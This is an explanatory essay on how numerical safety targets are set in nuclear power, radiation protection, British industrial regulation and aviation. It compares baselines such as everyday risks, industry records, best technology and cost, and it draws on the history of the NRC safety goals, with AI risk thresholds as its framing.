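# Numerical safety targets in high-hazard industries: how the numbers are set, whether they can be met, and what carries over to AI

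## What a numerical safety target is and what it can be compared with

A numerical safety target is a number for the harm, exposure or failure frequency that somebody will accept from a dangerous activity. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list nuclear, maritime, aviation and space regulators that mandate or recommend such targets, and they ask whether the companies building the most capable AI systems should use them too.

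Three examples show the range. US federal regulation limits the radiation dose of an adult who works with radioactive material to 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year (eCFR, *Occupational dose limits for adults*). The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports that in 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have about one such accident a century. Engineers now mostly state such targets as a core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's core suffers severe damage. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion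 per flight hour. A single aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

### Limits, goals and what the number counts

The three numbers differ in what happens when somebody misses them. The worker's dose is a legal limit. An employer who exceeds it has broken the law and faces enforcement, apart from a narrow exception for planned special exposures. The fuel-melt figure was meant as a safety goal, a target for judging rules and designs that is not a condition of the licence. The aviation figure falls between the two. The regulation on aircraft systems is binding, but the number is given in guidance. The current edition, the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to show compliance, though a manufacturer may propose another, and states that it does not have the force of law.

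Regulators often use a limit and a goal together. Each of the ACRS's 1980 criteria for accident risk had an upper number, above which the risk was unacceptable, and a lower number to aim for. British nuclear regulation has a similar pair for the risk of death to a member of the public, which Koessler and colleagues give as "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The two British thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so a claim that a plant "meets the target" is of little use unless it specifies which one.

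Targets also differ in whose risk they measure. Individual risk is the chance that one particular person is harmed, usually the most exposed, such as the neighbour at the plant fence. Societal risk is the total harm across everybody. A plant in empty country and a plant beside a city can impose the same individual risk on the nearest neighbour but very different societal risks. The ACRS proposed separate criteria for each, and for societal risk it gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, using a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is applied as a power, as such coefficients usually are, one accident with 100 early deaths counts as about 251 deaths, while a hundred accidents with one death each still count as 100. The weighting is a judgement about how much worse a catastrophe is than the same number of deaths spread out, and no measurement can settle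 whether it is right.

Most targets for accidents also combine a frequency with a consequence, and a frequency alone means little. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by the acceptable frequency of accidents of each size, with size measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. Two uses of the figure "one in a million per reactor-year" show why the consequence has to be specified. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested it for a serious accident, meaning one that gave doses above 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. In 1976 the ACRS proposed the same frequency, but by a serious accident it meant one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The 1976 target was much easier to meet, because a release can exceed the 1973 doses without killing nearly as many people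 as such a crash.

A badge can measure a worker's radiation dose, but nobody can measure a frequency of one in 10,000 years at a single plant, so engineers calculate it using a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The analyst lists the events that could start an accident, follows each one through the equipment and people that would have to fail, multiplies the probabilities along each chain and adds up the chains. As an invented example, suppose a site loses grid power once in 20 years, the emergency generators then fail one time in 500, and operators then fail to restore cooling one time in ten. That chain contributes 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00001 accidents a year, or one in 100,000 years. The result is right only if the later probabilities allow for the earlier events, because an earthquake that brings down the grid may wreck the generators as well. No method for applying PRA to an ordinary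 water-cooled reactor existed until the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975. Before that, engineers designed against a few hypothetical accidents, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that the accident data behind such estimates can come from too small a sample or too long a period, and that numerical estimates used alone can mislead.

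### Why a dose limit has no natural stopping point

For some injuries, a dose limit can mark the line between safe and unsafe. Skin damage, for example, appears only above a certain dose, so a regulator can set the limit some way below that dose and be confident that people who stay within it will not suffer the injury. Radiation specialists call injuries that have such a threshold tissue effects.

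Cancer is different, at least on the assumption that regulators have used for decades. Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero:

extra risk = k × dose

where k is a constant estimated mainly from people who received high doses, above all the survivors of the atomic bombings. Going from 5 rem to 4 removes a risk of k, and going from 1 rem to zero removes exactly the same amount. Nowhere on the line does the next reduction stop being worth something, and so the model cannot tell a regulator where to put the limit.

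It is not known whether the line is straight at low doses. The bomb-survivor data fit a straight line down to about 100 milligray, which for most external radiation is roughly 10 rem. Below that, a small increase in deaths can't be distinguished from normal variation, because about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. The NRC reviewed the question again in a proposed rule of July 2026, after a presidential order told it to reconsider the model and to consider "determinate" limits, below which no harm occurs. It concluded that the evidence does not support such a limit for cancer. A 2020 review it cites found that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well under the 5 rem that a worker may receive in a year. The NRC had a political instruction to look for a threshold, and the industry would have welcomed one, so its failure to find one is fairly strong evidence that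 nobody can at present defend a particular value. It is much weaker evidence that the line is straight, and the NRC accepts that the margin of error at very low doses includes no effect at all.

The same proposal would remove the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from the regulations, on the grounds that licensees had come to apply it "without a reasonable stopping point". The rule is not yet law, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the date for the final version.

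If the science of harm does not determine a safety limit, regulators have to set it on some other basis. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both assumed that the risk of harm rises in proportion to radiation dose, but they chose different limits for workers. The ICRP, the independent body whose advice most countries follow, cut its recommended limit from 5 rem a year to an average of 2 rem a year over five years. The NRC considered that recommendation when it revised its rules in 1991 but kept its limit at 5 rem a year, citing its regulatory experience.

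The British rules on airborne chemicals in force in 2001 made this distinction explicit. Where experts could identify an exposure with minimal risk to health, HSE set an "occupational exposure standard" at that level. Where they could not, as with many substances that cause cancer or asthma, it set a "maximum exposure limit" based on what good workplace practice could achieve, taking cost into account. The two numbers would have looked alike on a chart, but only the first meant that the air was more or less harmless. A scientific committee dealt with the exposure standards and passed the maximum limits to a committee that also weighed economic and social factors.

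Accident frequencies resemble the second kind. One core melt in 100,000 years is better than one in 10,000 years, and one in a million years is better still.

### Four baselines and four meanings of "achievable"

What a regulator can do is compare the risk with something else, here called the baseline. Four baselines recur across industries.

The oldest argument is a comparison with risks that people already bear. The NRC set its present dose limit for workers at a level where the risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in industries without radiation. In a 1988 public document, HSE compared the risks of nuclear power with other risks. Such a comparison can show that an activity adds little to the risks people already face, but not whether a plant can meet the number.

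A regulator can also base a target on the industry's own record. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft is an example. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains it as an overall objective of one accident in 10 million hours, divided among about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Such a target starts close to the achieved level, meaning the actual safety level of existing aircraft or plants. This makes it realistic, but it also carries over whatever level of risk the industry has accepted so far.

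The third baseline is the best available technology, which sets the target at the level the best equipment could achieve. Regulators differ on whether to consider cost when deciding what counts as available, and the resulting targets can be far apart.

The last comparison is with the cost of reducing the risk further. The test in British law is whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and HSE explains that the courts weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it. Doing this numerically requires a monetary value for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used a benchmark of about £1 million, taken from the appraisal of road schemes.

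"Achievable" has different meanings under these baselines, and much of the argument about targets comes from people using the word in different senses. It can mean that the average plant, or the best one, already meets the target. It can mean that someone could build equipment to meet it, or that meeting it is affordable, which depends on how much one thinks a prevented death is worth. It can also mean that an operator could produce enough evidence to persuade a sceptic that the target is met.

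The last sense is the easiest to overlook, because a plant could be safe enough to meet a very strict number without anyone being able to show it. In 1980 the ACRS doubted that anyone could demonstrate with high confidence a fuel-melt frequency much below one in 10,000 years, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It therefore left that goal unchanged and added a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted. For aircraft, European guidance as relayed by Sassofia (2024), a training firm, describes the rarest class of failure as one not anticipated in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they log 90 million hours, in which a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour would happen 0.09 times on average. Never seeing that failure would be reassuring, but a failure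 several times more likely would probably not have happened either.

### One plant, four targets

A hypothetical plant that stores chlorine near a town shows how far apart the baselines can be. The estimated frequency of a major release in its PRA is one in 5,000 years. A release would kill 100 people on average, and the nearest neighbour would have a one-in-ten chance of dying.

A target can be based on the industry's record. Similar plants have had two major releases in 4,000 plant-years, which gives a target of one release in 2,000 years. A target can also be based on the risks people already bear. Suppose the neighbour's yearly chance of dying in any other accident is 4 in 10,000, and the regulator lets the plant add one percent to it, or 4 in a million. Since one release in ten would kill the neighbour, the plant may have at most one release in 25,000 years. A target based on the best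 available technology would be one release in 50,000 years, which the newest plants achieve with double-walled tanks.

In this example, the cost baseline is £1 million per prevented death. An automatic valve costing £6,000 a year would halve the frequency to one in 10,000 and prevent 0.01 deaths a year. That is worth £10,000, so the plant should buy it. Double-walled tanks would then reduce the frequency to one in 50,000 and prevent another 0.008 deaths a year, worth £8,000. They would cost £400,000, so on this baseline the plant should buy only the valve.

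| Baseline | Target: at most one major release in | The plant today, at one in 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's own record | 2,000 years | Meets it |
| Cost of further reduction | 10,000 years | Misses it by a factor of 2 |
| Risks people already bear | 25,000 years | Misses it by a factor of 5 |
| Best available technology | 50,000 years | Misses it by a factor of 10 |

The plant already meets one of the four targets and could meet a second for £6,000 a year. The other two are technically possible but not affordable if preventing a death is valued at £1 million. A regulator who chose either would be implying that this value is too low or that cost does not excuse missing the target. Plants with a true release frequency of one in 5,000 years would have about a 45 percent chance of running for 4,000 plant-years without a release, so a clean record of that length would be weak evidence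 that a plant meets a target of one in 25,000. The operator's case for meeting that target would rest almost wholly on the PRA.

The order of the rows depends on the invented figures. Suppose the gas would instead drift over a city and give each of 100,000 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The expected toll would still be 100, and a societal target would not change. But the target based on the risks people already bear, which limits the risk to each neighbour, would loosen to one release in 250 years. The same plant would then meet that target by a factor of twenty.

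Anyone setting a numerical target therefore has to choose the baseline first, and that choice largely determines whether existing plants will pass. They then have to decide how far below the target an operator must go when further reductions are possible, and after that what evidence will count as meeting it. The regulator also has to consider how the target will affect behaviour, since an operator who expects every improvement to bring a stricter requirement has a reason not to improve. AI developers and their regulators face the same decisions in the same order, but the harms are harder to measure and the baseline can change within months.

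## Deriving a number from risks people already bear

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical safety goals for reactors in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Until then the law had required "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress had left the regulator to define the term. According to the NRC's history of the goals, nobody had quantified the risk that licensed plants still carried. A presidential commission and the agency's own inquiry both recommended that it explain more clearly how safe a reactor had to be. Seven years later, the NRC set the goal that a plant should add no more than a thousandth to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and of death from cancer.

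### From curies to deaths

F. R. Farmer's 1967 criterion measured accidents in curies of radioactive iodine. This measure helps an engineer decide which of two accidents matters more, but it can't be compared with an everyday risk such as the chance of dying on the road.

In October 1980, the ACRS, the NRC's advisory committee, made a trial proposal that expressed risk in deaths. For the people living closest to a plant, it set both its upper limit and its lower goal well below the sum of all their other risks, whatever their age, and below the risk from the main competing source of electricity. It made the figures for death soon after an accident five times stricter than those for death from cancer many years later.

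For society as a whole, the committee used coal as its baseline. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is a little more than a large reactor produces in a year. For reactor accidents, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity and a goal of fewer than two. The limit equaled the low end of the coal estimate and was a twentieth of the high end, and a range that wide could have justified many other limits.

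### What the industry proposed

Solomon and Nelson (1982), in a note for the RAND Corporation, assessed about 90 safety criteria and goals. Three that the nuclear industry proposed in 1981 differed widely, even though all three were based on familiar risks.

The Atomic Industrial Forum (AIF), a trade association, wanted the most exposed neighbour's yearly chance of death to rise by less than one in 100,000. For the whole population, it proposed a limit of less than 0.1 deaths a year for every 1,000 megawatts of capacity. A 1,000-megawatt plant running nonstop generates 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the ACRS's goal works out at about 1.75 deaths a year and its upper limit at about 8.8. The AIF's population limit was some 17 times stricter than the goal of the regulator's own advisers because the AIF started from a small fraction of the ill health that people suffer anyway, while the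 ACRS started from the death toll of coal.

Chauncy Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, put his upper bound at one death in 10,000 people a year, which he regarded as the risk people accept in routine living. His design target was one in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards impose on everybody. He left the 10,000-fold gap between them as a margin for error in the calculations. Starr also thought that regulators could rely heavily on self-interest, because an owner who wants to protect an expensive plant may need it to be safer than the public would demand. He accepted that the NRC would have to set the requirements for equipment that protects the neighbours but not the plant, such as the containment building around the reactor.

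General Atomics, a reactor designer, asked instead whether an accident was likely to happen at all before the country stopped using reactors. It proposed that plants should withstand any event more frequent than one in 10,000 reactor-years without identifiable injury to the public. It calculated that accidents rarer than one in a million reactor-years were 99 percent certain never to occur. Those figures are consistent with a national programme of about 10,000 reactor-years, such as 250 plants running for 40 years. The method left the limit on societal risk largely open. For accidents with a frequency of one in 10,000, the company proposed both a "balanced" policy that would allow 100 eventual cancer deaths and an "emphasized" policy that would allow 0.1.

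### A tenth of one percent

In February 1982 the Commission, the panel that heads the NRC, published its own draft. It kept the comparison with everyday risks and chose a ratio of 0.1 percent. In 1983 it adopted a revised version for a two-year trial, during which the staff could not use the goals in licensing and opponents of a plant could not litigate over them. The staff reviewed a few past decisions about reactors in general and found that the goals would mostly have led to the same decisions. This was a lenient test, because the result depended on how the reviewers applied the goals and treated uncertainty.

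The final policy statement of August 1986 has two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two quantitative health objectives put numbers on these goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer.

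The arithmetic is short. The usual calculation takes the American death rate from accidents as about 5 in 10,000 a year and the death rate from cancer as about 2 in 1,000:

prompt death: 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million a year

These are still the values in general use, according to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey of practice in more than twenty regulatory and technical bodies.

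| Proposal | What it starts from | Neighbour's added chance of death in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starr, upper bound | Risks of routine living | 1 in 10,000 |
| AIF | A small rise in yearly mortality | 1 in 100,000 |
| NRC, fatal cancer | 0.1% of cancer deaths | 1 in 500,000 |
| NRC, prompt death | 0.1% of accidental deaths | 1 in 2 million |
| Starr, design target | 1% of natural hazards | 1 in 100 million |

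The numbers in the table differ by up to a factor of 10,000, and nearly all of that range comes from the fraction each author thought small enough, with very little from the death statistics. The Commission justified its fraction, 0.1 percent, by saying that neighbours of a plant should have no special reason for concern. It added that a risk somewhat above that level would not necessarily be significant. So the Commission was confident that 0.1 percent was low, but its policy does not identify the level at which a plant becomes too dangerous.

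The percentage also ties the risk allowed from reactors to unrelated causes of death. More than 220,000 Americans, or nearly 7 in every 10,000, died in accidents in 2022, a large share of them from drug overdoses. Recalculating the first objective from that figure would allow a reactor about a third more risk because of the opioid epidemic. Regulators avoid this by leaving the number unchanged, so it no longer matches its definition.

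The draft and trial versions of the objective averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final version averaged it over everyone within 10. Most of the significant exposure would occur within 10 miles, so averaging over 50 mixes in many people at low risk and makes the objective easier to meet. The change was an improvement, but the figure still ignores how many people live near the plant, so it does not measure harm to society. A plant exactly at the objective would cause one expected cancer death every two years if 250,000 people lived within 10 miles, but one a century if 5,000 did, and it would pass in either case. *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (Callan, 1997), a staff paper to the Commission, notes that Commissioner Frederick Bernthal raised this problem in his separate views on the 1986 statement.

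A comparison of deaths also leaves out other kinds of harm. The ACRS discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers in 1980 but found no sound basis for a limit, and the Commission adopted none. Callan cited Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land can be a major part of the damage. At Fukushima in 2011, the radiation killed nobody promptly, but the authorities moved more than 100,000 people from their homes, and neither health objective would count that evacuation. The Commission also left out sabotage in 1983, saying it had no basis for measuring the risk.

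### One core melt in 10,000 years

The best-known figure in American reactor safety is a core damage frequency of less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. It does not come from any of these comparisons.

The ACRS chose a core-melt frequency of one in 10,000 because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower one. That is a sensible reason to distrust a claim of one in a million, but it has no bearing on how often a core melt would be acceptable. It also implies that the number should fall as analysis improves. The Commission seemed to expect such a change in 1983, when it wrote that the figure might need revision as knowledge grew, but the figure is still the same today.

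The AIF reached the same figure by considering how often accidents would happen across the whole fleet. It judged that the country could tolerate another Three Mile Island about once in several decades, given the number of reactors it expected. At one in 10,000 per reactor-year, 100 reactors would have one such accident a century on average, and 300 would have one every 33 years. Few core melts would kill anyone outside the plant, but the forum cared about their frequency because each would frighten the neighbours and cost the owners a great deal of money.

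The target this kind of reasoning gives for each reactor depends on how many reactors there are, though a per-reactor figure doesn't show this. A presidential order of May 2025 set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. If that meant 400 large reactors, each exactly at the target, there would be a core melt every 25 years on average. To keep the rate at one a century, the target would have to be one in 40,000 per reactor per year.

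The figure was also close to what analysts believed existing plants achieved. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 a year for the designs it examined. In the NRC's account, neither the committee nor the forum used that estimate to justify its goal. But when the ACRS restated the goal in 1987, it applied the goal to "all but a few existing plants", so it evidently thought that most of them already met the goal or could meet it.

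The Commission included the core melt figure of one in 10,000 in the 1983 trial, ranking it below the health objectives, but dropped it from the final statement in 1986. Bernthal wanted it restored. In 1987 the ACRS proposed a hierarchy with the two qualitative goals at the top, followed by the health objectives, then a limit on large releases, and finally the core melt figure and a measure of how well the containment works. In June 1990 the Commission accepted the figure as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations, but refused to make it a licensing requirement.

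Subsidiary in name, it is nonetheless harder to meet than the objectives above it. For a person near the plant, the yearly risk is the core damage frequency multiplied by the chance that core damage, once it happens, kills that person. A plant with one core melt in 10,000 years meets the prompt-death objective as long as that second chance is below

(5 in 10 million) ÷ (1 in 10,000) = 1 in 200.

Good containment and a quick evacuation might reduce a nearby resident's chance of prompt death in a core melt to one in 2,000. The plant could then average one core melt every 1,000 years, ten times as often as the benchmark allows, and still meet the prompt-death objective. Callan told the Commission in 1997 that some plants that were "safe enough" by the health objectives would fail a core damage goal.

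The NRC's chairman had asked for the staff's views on an ACRS recommendation to make the core damage figure a fundamental goal. Callan acknowledged that the public would find a promise to prevent meltdowns easier to grasp than a fraction of background mortality, and that analysts can calculate core damage with less uncertainty because they need not model what happens after the core melts. But he objected that a core damage goal on its own would encourage prevention without encouraging good containment, since a plant with a poor containment could meet it and still satisfy the health objectives. The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute also opposed the change and wanted the goals to stay focused on public health. Callan recommended that the Commission put off the decision, partly because the staff already used the benchmark and promoting it would change little. Travers (2001) took up the revision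 again in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* and wrote that the 1986 statement had mainly influenced the guidelines for backfits, which are changes that the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed.

In its 1990 decisions, the NRC reported that a sample of plants whose risk assessments it had reviewed did better than the health objectives required. The Commission wrote that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". The objectives may also have been loose, or the assessments too optimistic. The Commission thought the assessments uncertain enough that it ruled out using such numbers as licensing standards. By the NRC's own figures, the target derived from everyday risks required no further improvement at the plants sampled.

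The Commission then decided that current and future designs of the same class, such as ordinary water-cooled reactors, should have the same subsidiary objectives. Many other countries have since gone the other way. The survey by Gordon and colleagues includes these core damage figures:

| Country | Existing plants | New plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 (objective) | Same objective |
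| China | 1 in 10,000 (objective) | 1 in 100,000 (objective) |
| South Korea | 1 in 10,000 (objective) | 1 in 100,000 (objective) |
| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 (limit) | 1 in 100,000 (limit) |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 (objective) | 1 in 100,000 (limit) |
| Netherlands | 1 in a million (limit) | 1 in a million (limit) |

The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number. Comparisons across the table need some care, because some countries count earthquakes and floods while others count only failures inside the plant. Still, background death rates cannot explain why Hungary's figure is ten times stricter for new reactors than for old ones, since the neighbours of both face the same everyday risks. The stricter figure makes sense only as a judgement about what designers can achieve when starting from scratch.

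### The release that nobody could define

The third level of the ACRS's hierarchy caused the most trouble. In its 1986 policy statement, the Commission had proposed, for further study, that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it had not defined a large release.

In 1989 the staff suggested defining a large release as any release that could cause one early death outside the plant. The Commission wanted a definition that depended only on the plant, since the same release might kill people at one site and nobody at another. It also wanted the new measure to be a simple stand-in for the health objectives, without accidentally making the policy stricter. In 1990 it believed the measure and the objectives were within a factor of ten of each other.

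When the staff examined candidate releases at a representative site, they found that with a limit of one in a million years, any definition of a "large" release would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. Suppose a release just big enough to count kills one of the 1,000 people who live within a mile. If it happens once in a million years, the average person there has a yearly chance of one in a billion of dying from it, and the health objective allows 500 times as much. To match the health objective, the staff would have had to call a release "large" only if it killed about half the people within a mile, or else give up the figure of one in a million.

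In April 1993 the ACRS concluded that a large-release limit would either replace the health objectives or, if the staff made it consistent with them, add nothing. The Commission ended the work that June. The staff fell back on two figures, a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years and a chance of no more than one in ten that the containment then fails. Multiplied together, these allow core damage followed by containment failure once in 100,000 years, ten times the frequency in the 1986 proposal. By 1997 the staff were proposing the same number as a direct limit on large, early releases, meaning those that happen before people nearby have had time to leave.

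Other countries have defined a large release. Japan and South Korea set an objective of at most one release above 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 per million reactor-years. Caesium-137 is a long-lived contaminant and a fair proxy for ruined land. Canada uses the same frequency for new plants, and its definition includes any release that forces people to move away for a long time. The American attempt had failed to make the number agree with a fraction of the accidental death rate, which these regulators did not have to do.

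### Tolerable, broadly acceptable, and the death rate of children

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also began with nuclear power. After the public inquiry into a reactor at Sizewell, the inquiry's inspector recommended that HSE publish its view of what risks were tolerable. HSE did so in 1988, and in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) it set out the same figures for industry in general. A risk of death above one in 1,000 a year is intolerable for any substantial group of workers. For the public, who have the risk imposed on them for the wider good, the limit is one in 10,000 a year. Below one in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups, and HSE's inspectors will not usually press for further reductions. Between these levels, the employer must reduce the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

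HSE based these numbers on risks people already faced. An annual risk of death of one in 1,000 was about the highest that sizeable groups of workers ordinarily faced, though fishermen and a few small trades faced more. One in 10,000 was close to the risk of dying on the roads, where some 5,000 of Britain's 56 million people died each year in the 1980s. One in a million is tiny compared with the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about one in 100 a year over a lifetime.

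Almost no employer will exceed a limit set at the highest risk that workers ordinarily tolerate. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that its upper limits rarely come into play and that most British industries do much better. Around that time, about one employee in 100,000 died in a workplace accident each year, a hundredth of the limit, and even in construction the rate was under one in 10,000. HSE gave two reasons for setting the limits so high. It had set them for the activities that are hardest to control, and a hazard big enough to exceed them would usually have caused public alarm already. Almost all the pressure on an ordinary British employer to reduce risk therefore comes from the duty to do what is reasonably practicable.

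Britain's nuclear regulator applies HSE's two figures for the public to the risk of death for a person off a nuclear site, and calls them the Basic Safety Level and the Basic Safety Objective. For an accident that kills 100 people, the level is one in 100,000 a year and the objective is one in 10 million. New facilities should meet at least the level, and the regulator generally won't spend its own effort on improvements beyond the objective. The Dutch criterion for group risk allows an accident with n deaths a maximum yearly frequency of 0.001/n². For 100 deaths that is one in 10 million, the same as the British objective and a hundred times stricter than the British level. Dutch and British people face much the same everyday risks, so the difference again comes from how each regulator chose to use the comparison with those risks.

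The European standard EN 50126 describes the rule of minimum endogenous mortality as one way to set a safety target for railways. The rule starts from the death rate of the safest age group, children between about 5 and 15, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system may add 5 percent to that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The 5 percent allows for a person's exposure to around twenty technical systems at once. It is the only one of these fractions that has a stated justification, though the twenty is a guess. In much of western Europe the children's death rate is now 1 in 10,000 or less, so recalculating the allowance for a new railway would at least halve it. However, nobody has shown that railway safety can or should improve as fast as children's medicine has.

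### Limits on radiation dose

Dose limits for workers come from the same kind of reasoning, and in this case we can compare the limits with the doses workers receive.

The NRC last revised its radiation rules in depth in 1991, when it adopted, with some exceptions, the 1977 recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). According to the NRC, the limits in its earlier rules rested on implicit judgements about harm. The NRC meant the 1991 limit to match the risk of death in other industries.

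The 5 rem dose limit was acceptable by comparison with safe industries only because hardly any workers would receive a dose near it. The ICRP observed in 1977 that industries with a good safety record had no more than about one death per 10,000 workers a year. It put the risk of fatal cancer at about one in 10,000 per rem, so a worker who received the full 5 rem would take on a risk of one in 2,000, five times the rate in the safe industries. But where employers also kept doses down, the average dose was about a tenth of the limit. At half a rem, the risk was one in 20,000, half the rate in the safe industries.

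New studies of the atomic bomb survivors then raised the estimated risk, and the ICRP's 1990 advice put it at about 4 in 10,000 per rem for workers. At that rate, a year at 5 rem carried a risk of one in 500. The ICRP's lower limit, an average of 2 rem a year with no more than 5 in any single year, reduces the risk to about one in 1,250 a year. This is close to HSE's limit of one in 1,000 and far higher than the risk in a safe industry.

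The NRC stayed at 5 rem. It argued in 1991 that a lower limit was not urgent, because employers already had to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and the average worker was well below even the ICRP's new figure. The average was indeed that low, and it has fallen since. Reactor workers in the United States who receive a measurable dose now average about 0.1 rem a year, a fiftieth of the American limit and a twentieth of the international one. Under the linear model and the 1990 estimate, that dose carries a one in 25,000 risk of fatal cancer. This is very near the annual rate at which American workers die in accidents, though the cancers would come decades later. The comparison that the NRC made in 1991 still holds for the average worker, but it fails by a wide margin for anyone who receives the legal maximum of 5 rem year after year.

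If nearly everyone is below 2 rem, cutting the limit would have cost little, and it would have protected the minority in jobs such as industrial radiography whose doses run higher. The NRC in effect answered that the duty to reduce doses already protected these workers. That argument depends on the duty, which the agency's 2026 proposal would remove.

The limit for members of the public is 0.1 rem a year from a licensed activity, about a third of what the average American receives from natural sources. The usual estimate of cancer risk for a population of all ages is 5 in 10,000 per rem, so a person who received the full 0.1 rem would take on a yearly risk of one in 20,000. That is 25 times what the NRC's health objective allows for people around a reactor. A yearly dose of about 0.004 rem would match the objective. The NRC's design guideline for a reactor's routine emissions is almost the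 same, at 0.005 rem a year, and neighbours usually receive well under 0.001.

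## Deriving a number from the industry's own record

Aviation regulators derived their figure of one in a billion per flight hour from the accident record of aircraft already flying. This figure applies to each catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

### From one in a million to one in a billion

EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's code for large aeroplanes, sets out the arithmetic. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes produced about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems, such as electrical power or flight controls, accounted for about 10 percent of these. EASA then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions, meaning distinct ways in which its systems could cause a catastrophe, and gives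 each an equal share of the total:

all serious accidents: 1 in a million hours

accidents caused by systems: 1/10 × 1 in a million = 1 in 10 million

each of 100 failure conditions: 1/100 × 1 in 10 million = 1 in a billion

The first two figures are rough readings of the record, but EASA writes that regulators assumed the 100 "arbitrarily". They needed some such number because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until analysts have combined the results for every system on board. With a fixed share of the total, the engineers who design the hydraulics can work to a number without waiting for those who design the autopilot.

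The FAA traces the method to Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British regulators set the total of one in 10 million hours but at first set no number for individual catastrophic failures. Instead, they required that no single failure, however unlikely, should cause a catastrophe. During certification they found that adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed no more than 100 and divided the total equally. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept both the values and the rule about single failures. A part whose failure alone would bring down the aircraft therefore does not pass even if its calculated probability of failure is below one in a billion.

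E. Lloyd and W. Tye explained what the figure would mean in service in *Systematic Safety*, published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in 1982. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 300,000 hours in total. If all 100 failure conditions are exactly at their limit, one of them will cause a catastrophe in that fleet about every 33 years, which Lloyd and Tye considered close to "virtually never". Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*.

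Fleets are much larger now. Ladkin notes that Boeing has delivered between 11,000 and 12,000 of its 737s, though not all are still in service. A type with 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would log 30 million hours a year, and the same target would allow three catastrophic system failures a year. Even a single failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour would occur 0.9 times on average in 30 years. For the largest fleets, the number is therefore looser than the guidance's wording, which says that such a failure should never be expected in the life of a type.

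### Improvement or no worsening

EASA reasons that the systems of a new design should cause serious accidents no more often than aircraft systems had in the past. As worded, the target requires only that the accident rate not get worse.

Vertical, a helicopter magazine, instead puts the worldwide rate in the 1970s at roughly four accidents per million hours from all causes, which would mean four per 10 million hours from system failures. On this account, regulators wanted an improvement and chose a target of one per 10 million, a fourfold reduction.

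The two accounts probably count different events, since "accidents" usually include many in which nobody dies. *Aircraft System Safety* (Bond, 2006) reports fatal accident rates from the International Civil Aviation Organization that allow a rough check. They work out at 1.7 per million hours in 1975, 1.3 in 1985 and 0.8 in 1995. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of the fatal accidents in 1975, the rate of such accidents was 1.7 per 10 million hours, and the target required cutting it by about 40 percent.

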